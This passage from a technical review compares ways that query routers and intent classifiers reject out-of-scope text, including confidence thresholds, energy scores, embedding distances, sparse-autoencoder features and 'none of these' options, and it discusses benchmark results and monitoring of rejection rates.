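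The same arithmetic changes the choice of router. BERT has the second-worst GQR-Score in the full router comparison, yet it makes fewer errors here than Llama because OOD queries are rare. It is still a poor guard, since it accepts 401 of the 500 OOD queries. The SVM looks better than WideMLP for most purposes. It takes less than half the time, and its errors, weighted by severity, add up to less than WideMLP's at any of the three thresholds unless accepting an OOD query is more than 14 times as bad as a failed query. If speed doesn't matter, Llama is better than the SVM once accepting an OOD query is more than about four times as bad as a failed query.

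These figures assume that out-of-distribution queries come equally from the seven collections. A help page that receives mostly harmless off-topic questions would do better with WideMLP, which rejected 93 percent of the general questions even at a threshold of 0.75. The SVM rejected only 60 percent of them.

### Weaknesses in the design

The best threshold, 0.99, was the highest one in the results, so the true optimum could be higher. Raising the threshold further would improve the score as long as each point of ID accuracy lost came with a gain of at least 1.17 points in OOD accuracy. The average gain per point lost fell from 2.56 between 0.75 and 0.90 to 1.69 between 0.90 and 0.99. A test at 0.995 or 0.999 would show whether the score had peaked. Šléher and colleagues say they tried thresholds of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99, but they report results for 0.75, 0.90 and 0.99.

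The paper describes no separate OOD texts for choosing among these values, and all seven OOD collections contain only test texts. PyPI's *GQR-Bench (Guarded Query Routing Benchmark)*, the download page for the benchmark's software, also lists OOD texts only for the final test. If 0.99 was chosen because it scored best on those texts, 87.74 is somewhat higher than a developer who has to choose the threshold in advance should expect.

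Such a developer could use the 7,200 ID validation texts to set the false rejection rate at 5 percent. At a threshold of 0.75, WideMLP rejected or misrouted 6.3 percent of ID test texts, so this rule would probably give a threshold near 0.75. WideMLP's GQR-Score would then be about 82, roughly the same as the SVM's. Much of its lead over the other simple classifiers therefore depends on a threshold that the developer would not choose from ID data alone.

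The experiment also doesn't test the two main design choices. It has no softmax version of WideMLP, so we can't tell whether BCE helped. Nor does it try class-specific thresholds, although the benchmark has about 2,400 validation texts per domain, enough to estimate each threshold's false rejection rate with a standard error of only 0.4 points.

The published tables also do not give ID accuracy for each domain. WideMLP's 84.49 percent could mean that all three domains are close to 84 percent, or that law is at 98 percent, health at 97 and finance at 58. In the second case, a separate threshold for finance might help a lot.

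At least one comparison in the 2025 study probably contains a copying error. The study reports that two versions of Llama-Guard, the safety filter, recognised only 34.21 and 22.56 percent of the ID queries as safe. It gives the same two figures for the average share of OOD texts that these models flagged. The claim that these filters block most ordinary law, finance and health questions therefore needs checking.

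## Text that passes the threshold, and other ways to reject it

A confidence threshold rejects only low-confidence texts, so it misses texts outside the known classes that the classifier labels with high confidence. In the GQR-Bench test, BERT accepted all 128 machine-learning questions at a threshold of 0.99. Other detection methods catch some of the texts that a threshold misses, but each has its own weaknesses.

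### Near-OOD requests

The question about which machine-learning model best predicts share prices is hard to reject because it uses the vocabulary of finance.

Measuring vocabulary directly doesn't solve the problem. *Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) compared the words in new texts with the average word use in a classifier's training texts. Most OOD collections clearly differed from the training texts. But for a classifier of news stories, film reviews matched the training vocabulary more closely than unseen news stories did, so no single cut-off on word overlap would work in every case.

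Some near-OOD texts are hard to reject because their labels are debatable. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, trained a detector on one category of news at a time and treated the others as OOD. When business was the known category, the science and technology stories that scored as most familiar were mostly about earnings and markets, such as a report that the computer maker Gateway had a smaller quarterly loss. When science and technology was the known category, the business stories that scored as most familiar were often about telecoms networks and software releases.

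Accepting the Gateway story as business is hardly a mistake, so a developer should decide what each chatbot can answer before labelling test queries. If the finance chatbot can explain how banks use machine learning to detect fraud, a question about that is ID, even if it also involves other topics.

### Text in other languages

A Slovak question about a tenancy agreement is a legal question, but an English-only chatbot may be unable to answer it. Confidence doesn't measure what language a question is in or whether the chatbot can handle that question. On GQR-Bench, WideMLP and ModernBERT accepted a much larger share of the abusive Slovak texts than of the general questions.

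The simplest remedy is to identify the language before running the classifier, though language identification is less reliable for queries that are very short or mix languages. If the service supports several languages, the developer needs in-distribution validation texts in each one, because a threshold that rejects 5 percent of English questions could reject a much larger share of Slovak questions.

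### Altered text and floods of false alarms

Someone can also reword a text to make the classifier choose the wrong class. Chiang and Lee studied attacks that replace words with synonyms until the prediction changes, altering less than a quarter of the words. The altered texts still came from the known classes, so the error was misclassification, not acceptance of OOD text.

They compared these altered texts with ordinary ID and OOD texts inside BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. At each of the 12 layers, they fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class's training texts and measured how closely new texts matched these distributions. OOD texts stood out from the first layer onward. Altered texts looked like ID texts until the last few layers, but the classifiers' final confidence in them tended to be low.

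Chiang and Lee therefore propose first checking the internal features to find OOD texts, then using low confidence to find altered ones. The altered texts may have low confidence because the attacks stop as soon as the prediction changes. This can leave a text close to the boundary between two classes, where a threshold is likely to reject it. Attacks designed to produce high confidence would be harder to catch this way.

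An attacker can also exploit the threshold without altering any text, by causing the flood of false alarms that Guarrera and colleagues warn about. With the global threshold in their ImageNet test, 1,000 valid inputs from the class with the highest false-alarm rate would cause about 271 false alarms, compared with 50 at the overall rate of 5 percent. A separate threshold for each class would cut the 271 to about 100. If staff review every rejected query, the false alarms could make it hard for them to find the queries that need attention.

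### Signs of failure in use

Most of these problems show up when someone regularly checks the rejection rate for each predicted class and reviews samples of accepted text by hand. To calculate those rates, the system must record the top class even when it rejects the text.

Suppose the router assigns 1,000 valid queries a week to finance and rejects 50 of them. Then people start sending 200 machine-learning questions a week that the router also assigns to finance, and it accepts 180 of them. Finance's rejection rate rises only from 5.0 to 5.8 percent, which is easy to miss. But 180 of the 1,130 accepted queries, or 16 percent, are now off-topic. A random sample of 50 accepted finance queries would contain about eight off-topic ones.

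A flood of false alarms produces the opposite pattern. If an attacker adds 500 valid finance queries of a kind that the router rejects 27 percent of the time, the rejection rate rises to 12.3 percent, while the accepted queries look normal. A sample of the rejected queries would show that most were valid.

| Problem | Rejection rate of the predicted class | Sample of accepted text |
|---|---|---|
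| Near-OOD requests | Little change | Off-topic requests that use the class's vocabulary |
| Another language | May rise in one or two classes | Text in that language |
| Altered text | Rises if the changes lower confidence | Odd word choices and texts in the wrong class |
| Flood of valid queries | Rises sharply in one class | Mostly correct |

Label shift can also raise the overall rejection rate, which is another reason to look at each class separately. The samples of accepted texts should cover the whole range of confidence, since near-OOD texts often score well above the threshold. They should also be large enough that they are likely to include OOD texts. If 1 percent of accepted texts are OOD, a sample of 100 has a 37 percent chance of containing none, and a sample of 300 has a 5 percent chance.

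### Energy scores

If moving the threshold doesn't solve the problem, a developer can replace confidence with another score. In 2023, Baran and colleagues compared eight detection methods for text that need no OOD examples and no changes to the model. None was sensitive to every kind of OOD text, and ID texts with shuffled words were especially hard to detect. Rafe and Das cite a 2022 study by Varshney and colleagues that found no method that consistently beats softmax confidence across ID, OOD and adversarial text.

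Energy, or −log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)), is the easiest alternative because it needs only the logits. The classifier rejects a text when its energy is above a threshold. With any threshold between −2.01 and 3.99, it accepts the earlier text with logits of (2, −3, −3) and rejects the one with (−4, −9, −9), even though softmax gives both texts the same probabilities.

Energy can fail to separate texts that softmax confidence separates, especially when there are many classes. Suppose a classifier with 150 classes gives one text a logit of 5 for one class and −5 for the rest, and another text a logit of 0 for every class. Both texts have an energy of −5.01, because 150 small terms add up to about as much as one large one, but their confidences are 0.993 and 0.007. This may be one reason energy did much worse than confidence on the abstracts from 132 subject categories, while it worked well on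 images.

Energy should therefore work better than confidence when OOD texts get lower logits for every class but the gaps between those logits stay large. Standard softmax training doesn't ensure this pattern. A developer can set an energy threshold with ID texts alone, but needs some OOD texts to check whether energy separates them from ID texts better than confidence does.

### Distances in embedding space

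An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. A distance detector rejects a text that lies too far from every known example. Unlike a threshold on softmax confidence, it can reject a text that is far from every class but slightly nearer to one of them.

Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding*, built such a detector from a small sentence encoder that they didn't fine-tune. It works in four steps:

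1. Convert each training text to an embedding of 384 numbers.
2. Divide each intent's embeddings into two clusters, because people can phrase the same request in quite different ways.
3. Give each cluster a radius equal to the average distance of its texts from the centre, plus λ standard deviations. The distance gives less weight to dimensions that vary a lot within the cluster.
4. Accept a new text if it falls within the radius of at least one cluster.

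If a cluster's texts lie at an average distance of 20 from its center, with a standard deviation of 2, then λ = 1 gives a radius of 22. A text at a distance of 27.5 is 1.25 times the radius from the center, so the detector rejects it unless it falls inside another cluster.

A second model, about six times larger, then assigns accepted texts to intents. Each cell of the table gives the results for this system, softmax confidence and DOC, in that order.

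| Data | Classes known | F1 for rejection | Average F1 of known classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 25% | 59.3 / 90.8 / 95.0 | 51.0 / 75.5 / 71.8 |
| CLINC150 | 50% | 63.7 / 87.5 / 92.0 | 72.8 / 83.8 / 80.0 |
| CLINC150 | 75% | 63.9 / 83.9 / 87.1 | 83.7 / 87.9 / 66.3 |
| Stack Overflow | 25% | 11.7 / 62.5 / 94.5 | 42.7 / 56.3 / 73.6 |
| Stack Overflow | 50% | 26.9 / 71.2 / 89.7 | 66.3 / 77.4 / 75.5 |
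| Stack Overflow | 75% | 37.9 / 65.3 / 75.6 | 81.4 / 85.6 / 80.2 |
| Banking77 | 25% | 39.4 / 76.6 / 94.0 | 50.5 / 65.2 / 75.8 |
| Banking77 | 50% | 46.3 / 72.7 / 88.2 | 73.2 / 78.4 / 74.9 |
| Banking77 | 75% | 46.1 / 63.5 / 86.5 | 85.0 / 84.1 / 70.3 |

The distance detector was best at rejection in all nine settings, but its F1 score on known classes was below DOC's in seven. Xu and colleagues blame the second model for the lower scores, but the radius is probably also responsible. They used λ = 0.5 for CLINC150 and 1 for the other collections. If distances follow a bell curve, about 31 percent of a cluster's own texts lie outside its radius with λ = 0.5, and 16 percent with λ = 1. Some of these texts will fall inside another cluster, but the detector still seems very strict.

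That strictness helps when most texts are OOD. The system had the highest overall accuracy on all three collections when a quarter of the classes were known, but with three quarters known, its accuracy on CLINC150 was 79.8 percent, compared with 85.9 for DOC. Xu and colleagues also chose λ using some out-of-scope examples, which a developer may not have.

### Pretrained models without fine-tuning

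A distance detector depends heavily on its encoder. When Xu and colleagues replaced the sentence encoder with SmolLM-135M, the larger model from their second stage, the F1 score for rejection fell from 94.5 to 45.0 on Stack Overflow with a quarter of the classes known. The smaller sentence encoder had been trained to place similar sentences close together, as a distance detector requires.

Fine-tuning can also remove useful information. A classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative needs to recognise praise, but it doesn't need to distinguish films from restaurants. In Chiang and Lee's film-review classifier, restaurant reviews were easy to separate from film reviews in the early layers but became more similar to them in the later layers. News stories remained distinct from film reviews in all layers.

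Uppaal and colleagues (2023) avoid this loss in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* by measuring distances in a pretrained model without fine-tuning it. Detection was near-perfect when the OOD text came from a different domain, and in many cases the false acceptance rate was zero at 95 percent ID acceptance. The method needs ID texts but no class labels, so a developer can run it as a separate check in front of any classifier. It should catch the football question more reliably than the share-price question, which may lie close to real finance questions in a general-purpose embedding.

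Two methods that Shaheen and Mendelson compared show how the best detector can change with the kind of OOD text. Their own method follows a text through the layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model:

1. At each layer, a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the model's internal activity as a few active features, picks out features from a list of about 16,000.
2. The method keeps the ten strongest and counts, on ID texts only, how often each feature follows another from one layer to the next.
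3. A new text scores as OOD if its features follow each other in ways that were rare in the ID texts.

The other method divides the probability that a fine-tuned language model gives the text by the probability the original model gives it. A high ratio means the text resembles the fine-tuning data. The table gives the AUROC of both methods.

| ID text | OOD text | Layer transitions | Likelihood ratio |
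|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Film reviews | 91.7% | 99.8% |
| One news category (average of four tests) | The other three | 92.0% | 76.5% |
| 5 assistant intents (SNIPS) | 2 other intents | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| 150 intents (CLINC150) | Out-of-scope queries | 73.9% | 86.6% |

The likelihood ratio was almost perfect on film reviews, which are far-OOD for newsgroup posts, but much worse than layer transitions on the other news categories. Both performed poorly on CLINC150. Shaheen and Mendelson suggest that their features are too coarse to represent 150 specific intents. In Rafe and Das's test on a sample of CLINC150, plain softmax confidence from a fine-tuned BERT reached 97.5 percent. A developer with labelled examples of many narrow classes may therefore do best to start with an ordinary classifier.

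### A good ranking with the wrong threshold

In a 2026 benchmark, Rafe and Das show that a detector with a good AUROC can still accept many out-of-scope requests. For their CLINC150 sample, they chose each threshold on separate data so that about 5 percent of accepted in-scope requests would go to the wrong intent.

With this threshold, the hosted model Jev answered 92 percent of in-scope requests, and 4.7 percent of those answers were wrong. It also accepted 31 percent of out-of-scope requests, despite an AUROC of 92.1 percent. Kev-9B, with a similar AUROC of 93.3 percent, accepted only 1.5 percent of out-of-scope requests but answered just 61 percent of in-scope ones. Kev-9B made more mistakes on in-scope requests, so it needed a much stricter threshold to reach the 5 percent target, and that threshold also rejected nearly all out-of-scope requests.

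An accurate classifier has the opposite problem. The next table gives the results for classifiers that Rafe and Das trained on CLINC150, with Jev for comparison. The last column shows the largest share of in-scope requests that each can answer with at most 5 percent errors.

| Model | In-scope accuracy | AUROC | Answered at 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 91.3% | 92.1% | 93% |
| BERT | 94.0% | 97.5% | 98% |
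| Logistic regression on embeddings | 94.8% | 95.5% | 99% |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 95.3% | 98.9% | 100% |

DeBERTa gets fewer than 5 percent of in-scope requests wrong without rejecting any, so a threshold meant only to hold errors at 5 percent could be zero. That threshold would accept every out-of-scope request, even though DeBERTa ranks them best. Rafe and Das don't report false acceptance rates for the trained classifiers. Setting the threshold to reject 5 percent of in-scope requests would make better use of DeBERTa's ranking.

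A stricter limit on in-scope errors doesn't fix the underlying problem. With Learn-then-Test, for example, Jev answers only 53 percent of in-scope requests, and any extra out-of-scope rejections are a side effect. Rafe and Das recommend either a second threshold chosen on out-of-scope examples or an explicit out-of-scope option.

### A "none of these" option

A softmax threshold tests how far the top-scoring class is ahead of the other known classes. Adding a "none of these" option lets the model also compare "this is a finance question" with "this is none of the listed subjects".

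Suppose "none" always has a logit of 0. For a text with logits of (2, −3, −3), the probability of law is 0.87 and that of "none" is 0.12. For a text with logits of (−4, −9, −9), the probability of "none" is 0.98. Without the "none" option, softmax gives the two texts the same probabilities. The extra logit adds a fixed value to compare the other logits with, much as a sigmoid compares each class's logit with 0.

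In real models, the logit for "none" varies with the input. A trained classifier learns it from out-of-scope examples, so it may fail on requests unlike those examples. A model that reads descriptions of the options can use "out of scope" without examples, but only if it interprets the description as the developer intended.

Rafe and Das added an "out of scope" option to the 150 intents and again chose a threshold for the 5 percent error target. The router rejects a request if the model picks "out of scope" or if its confidence is below the threshold. The table includes three models not mentioned so far: Nimble-9B and decider-2b, which choose among supplied options, and Qwen3.6-27B, a general language model.

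| Model | Out-of-scope requests for which it picks the option | Accepted with threshold only | Accepted with option and threshold | In-scope requests answered with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 58.5% | 31.0% | 19.5% | 92.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B, stated probabilities | 71.5% | 33.0% | 17.0% | 94.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, option probabilities | 86.0% | 16.5% | 3.5% | 83.7% |
| Kev-9B | 84.0% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 61.0% |
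| Nimble-9B | 64.5% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 65.7% |
| decider-2b | 13.0% | 15.5% | 14.0% | 76.2% |

For Jev, adding the option to the threshold cut false acceptance from 31.0 to 19.5 percent without reducing the share of in-scope requests answered. These rates are imprecise, with 95 percent intervals of 14 to 50 percent and 7 to 31 percent. With the option alone, Jev would accept 41.5 percent of out-of-scope requests, so the two methods work better together than either does alone. If they failed independently, about 13 percent of out-of-scope requests would get past both (0.415 × 0.31). The actual rate of 19.5 percent is higher, which suggests that some requests tend to get past both.

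An out-of-scope option helps little if the model rarely picks it. The decider-2b model picked it for only 13 percent of out-of-scope requests, and its false acceptance rate barely changed. Its training on CLINC150's known intents may have made it favour them, but Mistral-Small-24B, a general language model without that training, picked the option for at most 30 percent. Rafe and Das suggest that wording may matter too. In another test of Jev, by Deußer and colleagues, an out-of-scope option caught 77.6 percent of such requests instead of 58.5 percent, though the mix of requests also differed.

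Adding the option can also make a model reject valid requests. Qwen3.6-27B wrongly picked it for 4 percent of in-scope requests and Kev-9B for 4.7 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for Jev. Even with the option, a model can mistake near-OOD requests for a listed class. On GQR-Bench, Llama-3.1-8B could choose "other" but still sent more than half of the machine-learning questions to law, finance or health.
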